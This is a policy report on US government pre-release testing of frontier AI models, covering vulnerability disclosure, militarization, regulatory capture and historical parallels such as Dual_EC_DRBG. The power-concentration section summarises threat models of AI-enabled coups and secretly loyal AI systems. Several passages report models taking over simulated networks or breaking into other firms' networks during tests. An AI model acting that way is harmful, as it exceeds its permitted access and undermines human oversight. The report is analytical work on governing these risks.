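In its first public count, for fiscal year 2023, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws but not how many it had kept secret. If a model found 1,000 flaws in a month, a board that spent ten minutes on each would need about 167 hours. In practice, the board would have to decide by category or leave the decisions to the agency that found the flaws.

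The government's new clearinghouse for AI-found flaws, called Gold Eagle, could take on some of this work by directing flaws toward repair. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises for it were overblown but that it could help organizations decide what to patch first. The NSA has a role in both the clearinghouse and the equities process, and it is unclear which would handle a flaw the agency found while testing a lab's model.

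### A worked example: 1,000 flaws in 30 days

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agency receives a model 30 days before its public release and uses it to find 1,000 unknown flaws, at a steady rate of about 33 a day. The agency reports some of them on the day it finds them and keeps the rest secret. Each reported flaw takes the same number of days to repair, including the time users take to install the patch, and nobody else finds any of the 1,000 flaws.

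If repairs take 15 days, only flaws reported in the first half of the 30-day window are fixed by release day. In general, the share of reported flaws fixed in time is (30 − repair time in days) ÷ 30. The table shows how many of the 1,000 flaws remain usable on release day.

| Share reported | 6-day repair | 15-day repair | 30-day repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 280 | 550 | 1,000 |
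| 50% | 600 | 750 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 920 | 950 | 1,000 |

If repairs take 30 days, all 1,000 flaws are still open on release day, however honest the agency was. A month after release, 100 would still be open if the agency had reported 90% of them, and 900 if it had reported 10%.

The agency also gets an advantage from flaws it reports. If repairs take 6 days, about 200 reported flaws are awaiting repair on any day after the first week, and the agency knows about all of them before most of the people at risk. Even if it reported every flaw, the agency would still be tempted to use flaws before they are repaired, so a rule against operational use would have to cover reported flaws as well.

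In practice, repairs are often slow. More than 99% of the flaws Mythos had discovered were still unpatched when Anthropic disclosed its findings, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Large organizations also delay installing patches because an update can break the system it is meant to protect, as Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* points out. The example exaggerates the danger in one respect, because a public version with good safeguards would not readily find the remaining flaws for an attacker. But a rival's model might find them before that version is released.

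Searching early would be the most useful change. If the agency found all 1,000 flaws on the first day and reported 90% of them, and repairs took 15 days, only the 100 unreported flaws would remain unpatched at release, compared with 550 in the table. A 30-day head start helps defenders most if they do most of the searching in the first week and report the flaws immediately to the companies that write the patches.

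### Could exclusive access concentrate power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) gives the most developed version of the worry that advanced AI could help someone seize power illegally. Anyone attempting this has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work. The risk grows if AI systems are loyal to a particular leader, openly or secretly, or if a small group has exclusive access to systems that are very good at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design. That group could then act before anyone else had comparable tools to resist it. Among other remedies, *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing such abilities among several independent parties and letting legislators and others check how people in power use AI.

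The cases of 2026 fall far short of this. The argument concerns AI that rivals or surpasses top human experts across many of these fields. About 40 organizations, including private companies, also had access to Mythos Preview, and its lead over public models may have been smaller than it looked. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models.

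The way the government acted in June is more worrying than the access it gained. Without formal agreement from other departments, one cabinet secretary could use an unpublished letter to cut off a product that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. He could then exempt chosen partners. Lutnick gave a security reason and lifted the controls within three weeks. But an administration that wanted a powerful model for itself and its friends could use the same procedure. This could do more harm if a lead in AI lasts longer or is worth more. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected at Kessler's hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies.

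Supporters of early access reply that somebody has to have the model first, and it should be the people who can fix the software flaws it finds. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can start immediately, while a hospital has to wait for a patch and then test it. The NSA protects military networks, so it has a good claim to be among the first users.

Supporters of early government access can also argue that if the government had stayed out, Anthropic alone would have chosen which organizations received Mythos Preview, so access would still have been unequal. Anthropic has limited staff and expertise, and if it overlooks a flaw in the software that runs a power grid, people who had no part in the choice will suffer. *Schneier on Security* concludes that such release decisions are more than one company's responsibility. *Policy Pulse* reports a concern that giving a defensive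 tool only to selected firms might break antitrust law.

This is a good argument for involving the government but a poor one for giving it exclusive control. A head start works by getting the model to many defenders, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would also want. It does not justify secret offensive use, and the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting details of many models and flaws in federal systems creates a target for thieves. Letting officials help choose who gets early access also gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with them. The nationality rule in Lutnick's June letter fits the defensive argument especially badly, because hospitals and banks in allied countries run much of the same software as American ones, and flaws that those institutions can't find or repair are open to the same attackers.

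## Does testing lead to militarization or capture?

By 2026 labs needed the goodwill of officials to sell to the Pentagon, and sometimes to release a model at all, while government testers needed the goodwill of labs to get models to test. Critics worry that testing could draw labs and civilian testers into military work, and that it could make testers reluctant to find fault. The dates of the labs' agreements and contracts are evidence against a simple version of the militarization worry. There is less evidence on capture, and it suggests more pressure from the White House and the Pentagon than from the labs.

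### The AI Now Institute's argument

The most developed criticism comes from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that labs and AI safety organizations have changed the meaning of "safety" in a way that helps the military adopt unreliable systems.

A risk threshold is the level of risk above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear plants of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people already accept in daily life. Engineers could calculate the risk of a design, but Starr thought that in a democracy, society had to decide how much risk to accept.

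Khlaaf and West find no comparable public threshold for AI, and they argue that the labs have filled the gap with their own. They call this "safety revisionism", in which the labs keep the terms of safety engineering but change their meaning. A safety case, for instance, is traditionally a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help set its targets. Khlaaf and West think this is backwards, because a safety case should show that a system meets a target derived from a threshold that society has already accepted.

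They also argue that defense officials have begun to accept general tests of a model's abilities in place of the older practice of testing a system for its intended use. Their main American example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was supposed to develop a way of evaluating generative AI for defense but tested general capabilities instead. A new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" then replaced it. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. An officer can learn little from a model's good score on puzzles about whether it can translate an intercepted Arabic phone call well enough to help choose a target.

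Secrecy makes this harder to correct, because labs conceal how they build their models and the military classifies how it uses them. Khlaaf and West also expect the damage to spread to civilian safety standards, because military standards influence them.

Safety engineers grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed. At the lowest of four levels, a system may fail 1% to 10% of the time, and at the highest no more than 0.01%. The classifier that Anthropic built with the government's nuclear experts missed 5.2% of harmful prompts in its preliminary test, which would put it at the lowest level. The comparison is rough and, if anything, understates the classifier's weakness, because these levels suit equipment that breaks down at random, whereas an attacker keeps looking for prompts that get through.

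Khlaaf and West are right that a test of dangerous abilities can't certify a system for war. Testing whether a model can break into a simulated company network doesn't measure how often it will misread a satellite photo. But they also dismissed many claims about dangerous abilities as speculative, and later evidence has weakened that criticism. In 2026, UK AISI observed Mythos 5 taking over a simulated company network, and Anthropic's models found thousands of flaws in real software.

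They also expected technologists to decide how much risk was acceptable. Since June 2026, the NSA's director has been responsible for applying a classified threshold for hacking ability. This moves part of the decision from the labs to the government but gives the public no say, so it addresses only half of their complaint.

Their account of the Pentagon has more support. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop after the 2025 contracts that the department had halved the office that tests whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. She added that proper testing usually takes far longer than those contracts allowed. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" its testing of major weapons systems and its assessment of civilian harm. The center also questions whether the department can get enough data from companies to check their products.

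But the Pentagon can cut its own test office without CAISI's involvement. No known published contract or order cites a CAISI result as the reason for fielding a model. The evidence so far suggests that military standards have weakened mainly because the department is in a hurry, and that civilian safety tests have played little part.

### What supporters of testing reply

People who support government testing have mostly had to defend it against budget cuts rather than this argument. In February 2025, when layoffs threatened the center that became CAISI, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2025) that closing it would do nothing for American companies' competitiveness and would undermine efforts to make AI tools safe. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy warned that the government would lose expertise when it most needed it.

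Their position is closer to AI Now's than it first appears. Khlaaf told The Intercept in September 2026 that independent assessments would serve the public better than companies' accounts of their own risks. She found that the labs' forecasts offered little evidence and focused too much on an arms race and science-fiction dangers. She also doubted that companies whose models had broken into other firms' networks during tests were fit to design the guardrails. In a Politico interview the same month, listed by the AI Now Institute, her colleague Boyan Milanov said industry self-regulation would "never be reliable enough to replace proper safety".

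Both camps therefore want someone outside the labs to do the testing, but they disagree about whether bodies like CAISI measure the right thing. Supporters can answer that CAISI tests how a model could be misused, not whether soldiers can rely on it, and that its results do harm only if officials treat them as proof of reliability.

It is less clear that CAISI is independent enough to satisfy AI Now. The Office of Senator Budd praised CAISI's staff as a trusted resource for "America's top AI innovators", a description that might fit an adviser better than an inspector. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to ABC News. OpenAI may want this because the tests improve its products, reassure customers, or are easy to pass, but the request alone doesn't show which.

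### Testing agreements and contracts, lab by lab

If testing led labs into military work, their testing agreements should come before their defense contracts. The table compares the dates of each company's first announced agreement with CAISI and its first major Pentagon deal involving AI models.

| Company | First announced CAISI agreement | First major Pentagon deal | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
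| OpenAI | August 2024 | June 2025 | Testing, by about 10 months |
| Anthropic | August 2024 | July 2025 | Testing, by about 11 months |
| Google | May 2026 | July 2025 | Contract, by about 10 months |
| xAI | May 2026 | July 2025 | Contract, by about 10 months |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | On classified systems for years before | Military work, by years |
| Reflection | None announced by May 2026 | May 2026, for classified networks | Military deal |

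The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that five labs had CAISI agreements in May 2026. Reflection, which DW describes as a startup making powerful open-source AI, was not one of them.

A lab evidently doesn't need a testing agreement to win a defense contract. Labs with agreements didn't get more money in 2025 either, since the Pentagon gave all four labs the same contract ceiling and initial sum.

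Testing didn't protect Anthropic's military business either. The Pentagon moved to exclude the company about 18 months after it signed with CAISI. CAISI still tested Anthropic's models in June 2026, while one of the Pentagon's two designations against the company was in force. That would be surprising if testing were mainly a way for the Pentagon to recruit labs.

The order of events for OpenAI and Anthropic fits the theory, but the Pentagon made all four awards within about a month, which suggests that the timing depended on its buying schedule rather than on the labs' testing histories. By then, OpenAI also had another route into defense through a partnership with the weapons company Anduril, which it announced in December 2024 and which Khlaaf and West cite.

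A common cause explains the dates better. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, officials across the government realized that the technology mattered. Some set up testing institutes, while the Pentagon's Task Force Lima spent almost 18 months on studies before it endorsed further investment, according to Breaking Defense. The Pentagon already wanted to buy from Silicon Valley. Ash Carter, President Obama's last defense secretary, set up an office to deal with technology companies there years before any government tested a frontier model.

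In May 2026, the Pentagon announced classified-network deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI's owner, SpaceX. Four days later, NIST announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. If one set of deals prompted the other, the Pentagon deals probably prompted the testing agreements. But no official has publicly connected them, and the government's alarm over Mythos that spring could have hastened both.

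The dates leave several other possibilities open. Labs and officials can talk without announcing an agreement, and NIST's slides from March 2026 could be read as listing memoranda with three labs when NIST had announced only two. By the time of the first award, the Pentagon's AI office had also belonged for seven months to the taskforce that helps CAISI test models, so its staff may have learned from those tests what to buy. A test can also influence later orders even if it didn't influence the first. An official who sees that a model is unusually good at writing exploits might ask the lab for a version tuned to write them better.

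But procurement gives the military a more direct way to shape models. All four 2025 contracts provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, according to The Intercept. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, thinks such terms cast doubt on the limits the labs say they have set. It is also unclear whether the labs gave the Pentagon their model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that the government could do "a lot more" with the weights than with ordinary access.

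### How a tester could be captured

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets a demanding definition of capture, requiring both a policy outcome that harms the public interest and industry influence that brought it about. It would be a failure but not capture if CAISI missed a flaw because it had too few staff. If CAISI hid a flaw because the White House told it to, that would be capture in the broader sense used here, but it would meet the paper's definition only if industry influence led to the instruction.

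Money is the obvious way for labs to influence officials, but it gives them little influence over CAISI because Congress funds the center and no lab does. However, Anthropic has promised computing power for government research, and CAISI's budget is so small that it could come to rely on such gifts. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said some government posts already depend on outside funding. The Pentagon pays the labs, so money there gives officials more influence over the labs than it gives the labs over officials.

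CAISI depends heavily on the labs for models and information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make an industry prone to capture: rapid innovation, a knowledge gap between companies and officials, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, and those people have a stake in the answer. Because labs hand over their models voluntarily, a CAISI tester who expects to need a lab's next model in six months has a reason to phrase criticism gently, even if nobody asks them to.

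A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds". The staffer compared this to disputing a strategy with the military using the military's own statistics, which the military understands better than anyone else and can produce more of. When the Pentagon buys AI, both the seller and the buyer have this advantage over anyone overseeing the sale.

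Influence can also work through a shared outlook, without any threat or payment. People who have the same training, friends and fears tend to find the same arguments persuasive. Much of Khlaaf and West's criticism is about this. A tester who already believes that the United States must beat China in an AI race may see a military sale as good news and a demanding standard as a delay the country can't risk. But sharing an outlook doesn't by itself distort people's judgment, and testers may worry about the same dangers as lab researchers because the dangers are real.

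### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and think tank staff, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or shaping which problems officials discuss, as an important way that companies gain influence. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13, and withholding or selectively releasing information came up in nine.

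Most of these experts did not think that US AI policy was already captured. They worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed the classic fear that large companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. One AI ethics researcher complained that other uses of AI, including military ones, go unnoticed because so much attention is paid to text and image generation.

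The interviews took place before CAISI signed its first agreement, and they dealt mostly with legislation and lobbying. They show which channels knowledgeable people considered important, but not how often those channels changed a decision.

Later work covers more cases but has similar limits. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common were the spread of narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation", and breaches or contentious readings of existing law. The articles all concerned the European Union's negotiations over its AI Act or three international AI summits, when companies had unusual reason to lobby, so the count can't be used to estimate the usual rate of influence. News reports of lobbying also don't establish that the lobbying worked.

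*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a partial rebuttal. It argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to shut out competitors, and that many other groups would try to sway a central AI regulator, including doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies. The second point applies more strongly to a security tester, because the military and the intelligence agencies also have interests in what it finds. They don't need to lobby from outside because they already take part in the tests.

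None of this research examines whether a lab's influence changed the result of a government test of a frontier model. To find out, someone would have to compare the testers' first draft with the version the lab received, but CAISI's agreements keep such exchanges confidential.

### People who moved between labs, testers and the military

Staff have moved in every direction. These are some of the better-known examples:

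| Person | Earlier role | Later or additional role |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA and head of US Cyber Command | Member of OpenAI's board from June 2024 |
| Kevin Weil, Andrew Bosworth, Shyam Sankar and Bob McGrew | Executives or former executives at OpenAI, Meta and Palantir | Lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve from June 2025 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the center that became CAISI | Joined Anthropic in 2025 |
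| Paul Christiano | Led alignment research at OpenAI | CAISI's head of AI safety |
| Collin Burns | Researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | Briefly CAISI's director in April 2026 |
| Chris Fall | Office of Naval Research and Energy Department | CAISI's director until July 2026 |
| UK AISI's interim director | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency | Appointed in September 2025 |

Fall's earlier career, described by NDTV, shows that a tester can have ties to the defense establishment as well as to the labs.

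Such links show that people had opportunities to influence each other. Nakasone knows how NSA officials view hacking tools and can explain this to OpenAI's board, and an executive who serves in the Army Reserve meets officers who may later buy software. A tester who hopes for a job at a lab may treat it leniently long before applying, which a list of job changes can't show.

The links do not show that anyone made a different decision because of them. The Army held its ceremony for the four executives only days before OpenAI won its Pentagon contract, but negotiations for the contract must have started earlier. CAISI found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent while a former OpenAI researcher led CAISI's safety work. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, has become one of the industry's sharpest critics.

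Links to the labs would be common even without capture, because so much of the expertise is inside them. An advocacy group executive told Wei and colleagues that AI resembled nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry. A ban on hiring from labs would leave CAISI with fewer people who could find a difficult jailbreak.

A French case in the same study comes closer to proof of influence. Cédric O, a former high-level official who had been critical of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would exempt the company from some requirements. There is no public record of similar lobbying by the people in the table, so their moves are better treated as reasons for disclosure and recusal than as evidence of wrongdoing.

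The movement of staff between government and the labs could still become a bigger problem. A think-tank expert told Wei and colleagues that it might eventually reach "a scale that we see in the defense sector". Officials who test models and those who buy them would then be hoping for jobs at the same few companies.

### Labs softening testers, or the state bending both

The case that labs have made their testers more lenient rests mostly on incentives. CAISI needs the labs' cooperation, and their 2026 system cards don't credit it with finding any flaws. But CAISI and UK AISI have both reported serious weaknesses to the labs, which fixed many of them and published some. No leaked draft or former employee has publicly shown that CAISI weakened a finding to please a lab.

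There is better evidence of pressure from the state, including Burns's removal, the halt to CAISI's public reports, the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, and Commerce's controls on two of the company's models. Anthropic had cooperated with government testing for well over a year before the Pentagon and Commerce acted against it.

However, the two kinds of pressure can combine. Transformer reports that several business leaders were among those trying to influence President Trump over Mythos and Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while another White House official pushed for terms friendlier to industry. A company that can reach such people has little need to win over a tester at CAISI. That would support the critics' fear that the White House will mute the center's findings. According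 to ABC News, Trump has asked the labs for "tremendous self-policing", and the administration has not said how it will check that they comply.

The public record has more evidence of political control over labs and testers than of labs' control over testers. The comparison is not quite fair, because political pressure produces orders, dismissals and lawsuits, while a tester who drops a criticism to keep a lab friendly leaves almost no record. The lack of evidence for this kind of capture is therefore weak evidence that it isn't happening, especially because CAISI stopped publishing the reports in which outsiders might have noticed it.

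CAISI has not become a military testing center. It still works on chemical and biological dangers to the public, and its published assessments don't rate models as weapons. But some members of Congress have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department, whose mission to promote growth can conflict with safety. According to Transformer, the options include the Energy and State departments and the Pentagon. No move is imminent, but a move to the Pentagon would put the civilian tester under the department that buys the models.

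## What happened when other agencies combined these roles

US agencies have combined conflicting jobs before, and three cases have left a good record of what followed.

| Case | Conflicting roles | Remedy | Nearest counterpart in AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety | Congress split the agency in 1974 | The Commerce Department, which promotes US industry and houses CAISI |
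| Dual_EC_DRBG, an encryption standard | The NSA helped to write encryption standards and also breaks encryption | NIST dropped the algorithm and paid for more expertise of its own | The NSA's part in testing models' hacking ability |
| Weapons testing | The armed services judged the weapons they were buying | Congress created an independent test office in 1983 | The Pentagon's checks on the AI it buys |

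People remember these cases because something went wrong. They can show how a conflict does harm and how well a remedy held up, but not how often agencies with two such roles fail.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made commercial nuclear power possible in the United States. It required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage the use of nuclear power and to regulate its safety, according to the official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over as regulator. Companies needed the Atomic Energy Commission's license to run a reactor, so a strict safety rule could slow the industry the commission was supposed to build up.

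During the 1960s, a growing number of critics argued that the commission's rules on radiation protection, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment were too weak. Many blamed the double role, according to EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Commission (AEC)*. But the NRC points out that regulating a new industry was difficult, so the double role may not explain every weak rule.

By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. They presumably saw that the public would not trust a safety approval from an agency that also had to promote nuclear power. President Gerald Ford signed the law splitting the commission on October 11, 1974. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, and a separate research agency took over development and joined the Energy Department in 1977, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians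 at the two successor agencies.

The split ended the formal conflict but did not immediately solve the problem. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's work. The NRC had inherited its regulatory staff from the Atomic Energy Commission, and some of their habits remained four years after the split.

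CAISI, in the Commerce Department, is the closest AI parallel to the nuclear case because it tests American models and also has a role in promoting them. The nuclear case is a good argument for giving the promotional role to someone else. It is less relevant to the NSA, whose conflict comes from using the models.

The comparison fails because CAISI lacks the NRC's legal power. The NRC inherited the authority to refuse a license, so its independence affected every plant. No federal law requires a license for a frontier model. Even if Congress copied the 1974 split exactly and separated CAISI from Commerce, the center would inherit only voluntary agreements, and labs could still refuse testing. It might even lose some access, if labs cooperate partly because the center also helps them.

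### Dual_EC_DRBG and the NSA's advice

Encryption depends on secret keys, and computers make those keys with random number generators. Someone who can predict a generator's output can break most of the encryption that relies on it.

NIST, the agency that now houses CAISI, writes encryption standards for unclassified federal systems, and companies around the world adopt them. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA. In 2006 NIST published a standard that offered four random number generators. The NSA had contributed two of them, including Dual_EC_DRBG.

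Dual_EC_DRBG uses a secret internal number and two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. It multiplies Q by the secret number to produce its output, and multiplies P by it to get the next secret number. Normally nobody can work backward from the output. But whoever chose the constants could have created a trapdoor, or hidden way in, by making P a known multiple of Q. They could then multiply an output by the same factor to get the next secret number and predict everything that follows. The generator drops some bits of each output, but so few that an eavesdropper with the trapdoor can guess them.

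The NSA supplied P and Q. It told NIST that it had generated them in a secure, classified way, although it could have used a public method that let anyone check them.

Outside researchers pointed out in 2005 that a trapdoor was possible and showed in 2006 that the output was slightly biased. Discarding more bits would have fixed the bias and made a trapdoor impractical to use. NIST accepted the NSA's argument that this fix was unnecessary. It added a method for generating other constants, but it recommended the NSA's constants and required products to include them to receive government validation. More than 50 validated products or components eventually included the algorithm.

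NIST asked outside experts to review what had happened, and the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) contains their individual reports. One of the experts, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, found that NIST had no staff with expertise in elliptic curves when it made these decisions. Its employees were short of time, so they concentrated on the algorithms they understood and deferred to the NSA on the one they didn't.

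NIST also told the reviewers that it had not changed the algorithm further because the Defense Department was already using it. According to Steven Lipner, a Microsoft security executive on the panel, the NSA wanted existing devices to qualify for validation. Equipment that one government customer already owned therefore helped keep a doubtful algorithm in a standard meant to protect everyone.

In September 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA program to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Within days NIST recommended against using Dual_EC_DRBG.

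The reviewers disagreed about whether the NSA had planted a trapdoor. Felten thought it "highly likely". Lipner saw no clear sign that either agency had deliberately tried to weaken the algorithm, but he found many failures of process. The NSA sent nobody to the panel's main meeting, and its correspondence with NIST was still under review by the NSA, so the panel lacked some of the evidence. Felten's main criticism applies whether or not there was a trapdoor. He thought NIST should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one, instead of asking only whether it did.

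The committee concluded that NIST could take the NSA's advice but had to be able to "assess it and reject it when warranted". It urged NIST to hire more cryptographers, work more openly, and ask for changes to the consultation requirement where that requirement hindered its work.

The committee had good reason not to recommend cutting the NSA off. In the 1970s, the NSA influenced an earlier standard, the Data Encryption Standard. Unexplained changes to the standard's internal structure turned out to protect it against an attack that academic researchers discovered only years later. The NSA also argued for a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break. For years, outsiders could not tell which change had strengthened the standard and which had weakened it.

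NIST removed Dual_EC_DRBG from its draft standard in April 2014 and put an additional $6 million into its cryptographic work (NIST, 2015). It promised to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it, and to let people appeal when it had not followed its procedures. In February 2015 it was still reviewing its agreement with the NSA. These changes made NIST better able to question the NSA's advice, but the NSA kept both of its missions and remained an adviser to NIST. It is hard to know whether the changes would prevent another such case, because a well-hidden trapdoor leaves no evidence.

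CAISI is in much the same position as NIST was. It is a small civilian body that needs the expertise of agencies with an interest in breaking into computers. The NSA's position is stronger now because it decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers, whereas it only advised on encryption standards.

The AI case differs from the encryption case in two ways. A bad encryption standard puts a weakness into products that millions of people use, whereas a bad test leads officials to scrutinize the wrong models, which is serious but does not by itself make anyone's computer less safe. The AI case is worse in the other respect, because cryptographers could read Dual_EC_DRBG and found the problem before NIST published its standard, but outside researchers cannot read the NSA's classified benchmark. Even with the algorithm public, NIST took eight years after the first warning to advise people to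 stop using it, and did so only because of a leak.

### The Pentagon's independent test office

Before 1983 the armed services largely decided for themselves whether the weapons they were buying worked. The M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests. Congress responded by creating the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, according to an August 2026 letter from two Democratic lawmakers (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

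The services still run most of the tests. The director's office approves their plans for the programs it oversees and confirms that the tests took place, as POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* explains. (POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is a watchdog group that opposes the cuts described below.) The law also requires an annual report to Congress with an unclassified version, so a program manager cannot assume a bad result will stay inside the Pentagon.

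On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The official reason, given with the order in the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), was that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that cutting them would save more than $300 million a year.

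The size of the staff cut at the Pentagon's testing office depends on the starting figure. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted the people working there, while GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit of the reorganization, counted authorized positions. The lawmakers' letter cites a higher figure from the GAO audit.

| What the figure counts | Before the order | After the order | Cut |
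|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, civilian and military (Military Times) | 94 | 45 | 52% |
| Civilian positions in GAO's staffing table | 89 | 30 | 66% |
| Civilian positions cited in the lawmakers' letter | 126 | 30 | 76% |

GAO's table omits an emerging technologies directorate that the reorganization abolished, which may explain part of the gap between 89 and 126. By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 civilian positions, about half of the 89 that the table shows for the period before the order.

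Even at $250,000 each, cutting 96 positions would save only $24 million a year, so most of the claimed $300 million saving would have to come from elsewhere, such as the outside contractors whose support the memo also ended. The lawmakers wrote that as of May 2026 the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the reorganization.

The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025, according to GAO. Some programs had finished testing or ended, so staff shortages explain at most part of the drop. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that weapons with undocumented faults were now more likely to reach troops. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

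Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO described a risk and did not identify a faulty weapon that had slipped through. Hegseth has defended taking more risk in buying weapons as a way to reduce risk in combat. He has a point, because soldiers can also die waiting for equipment stuck in testing. GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) maintains that the office kept its "objectivity and independence", but Carroll Quade, who signed it, owed his position to the memo that ordered the cuts.

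Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office's annual reports disappeared from its website in summer 2026. The Pentagon called this a security measure. The old files were still on its server on August 17, though nothing linked to them, and POGO reposted them. The law requires an unclassified report to Congress, but removing old copies from a website does not clearly break that law.

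### What the cuts meant for military AI

The test office had been preparing for AI before the cuts. It sponsored research on how to test systems that keep changing after delivery, published in the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023). In December 2024 it issued *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which sets out procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

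The first sponsor listed on the research was the head of the emerging-technologies directorate, which no longer exists. Its closure probably weakened the office's work on AI, but no public audit has measured this. The office kept more of its capacity in the neighboring field of cyber, where its team went from ten positions before the order to nine in January 2026. Over the same period, the land warfare team fell from 19 positions to five.

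The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 may matter more than the lost positions. Under the strategy, a main criterion for future purchases is that new models can be fielded within 30 days of their public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy also sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not written into law, and lists testing among the possible barriers. "We are blowing up these barriers," Hegseth said, as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The 2024 manual is department policy, not statute, so the board could presumably waive much of it.

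According to Lawfare, this strategy is less cautious than the framework for assessing AI that Congress put in its latest defense act, but it is doubtful that the Pentagon will apply that framework as cautiously as its text suggests. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that a separate Pentagon office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026.

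A commentary in Responsible Statecraft argues that with fewer staff, the test office will have to rely more on analysis from the military services and companies whose weapons it judges. CAISI already relies on labs and security agencies in this way.

But the two bodies test for different things, since CAISI looks for misuse rather than reliability in combat. The Pentagon can also make testing a condition of buying a weapon, whereas CAISI depends on labs agreeing to be tested. And a tank stays much the same for years after its tests, while a lab may replace its model within months.

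The 2025 memo shows the limits of protecting a testing office by law. The statute kept the office in existence and preserved its core duties, but Hegseth could still remove most of its civilian positions with a two-page order. He also told the office to drop functions that the law did not require. Work on a new technology is especially vulnerable to such an order, because Congress usually writes the law before the technology arrives. CAISI has even less protection, because no statute sets out its duties.

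## Ways to keep testing independent of buying

American reformers have proposed a statute for CAISI, outside assessors, private auditors and a new parent department. These designs can be compared by how well they limit military reuse of what testers receive, resist pressure from labs, resist pressure from the president's officials, and keep access to classified expertise. Britain and France already have two working arrangements.

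### Britain's well-funded tester

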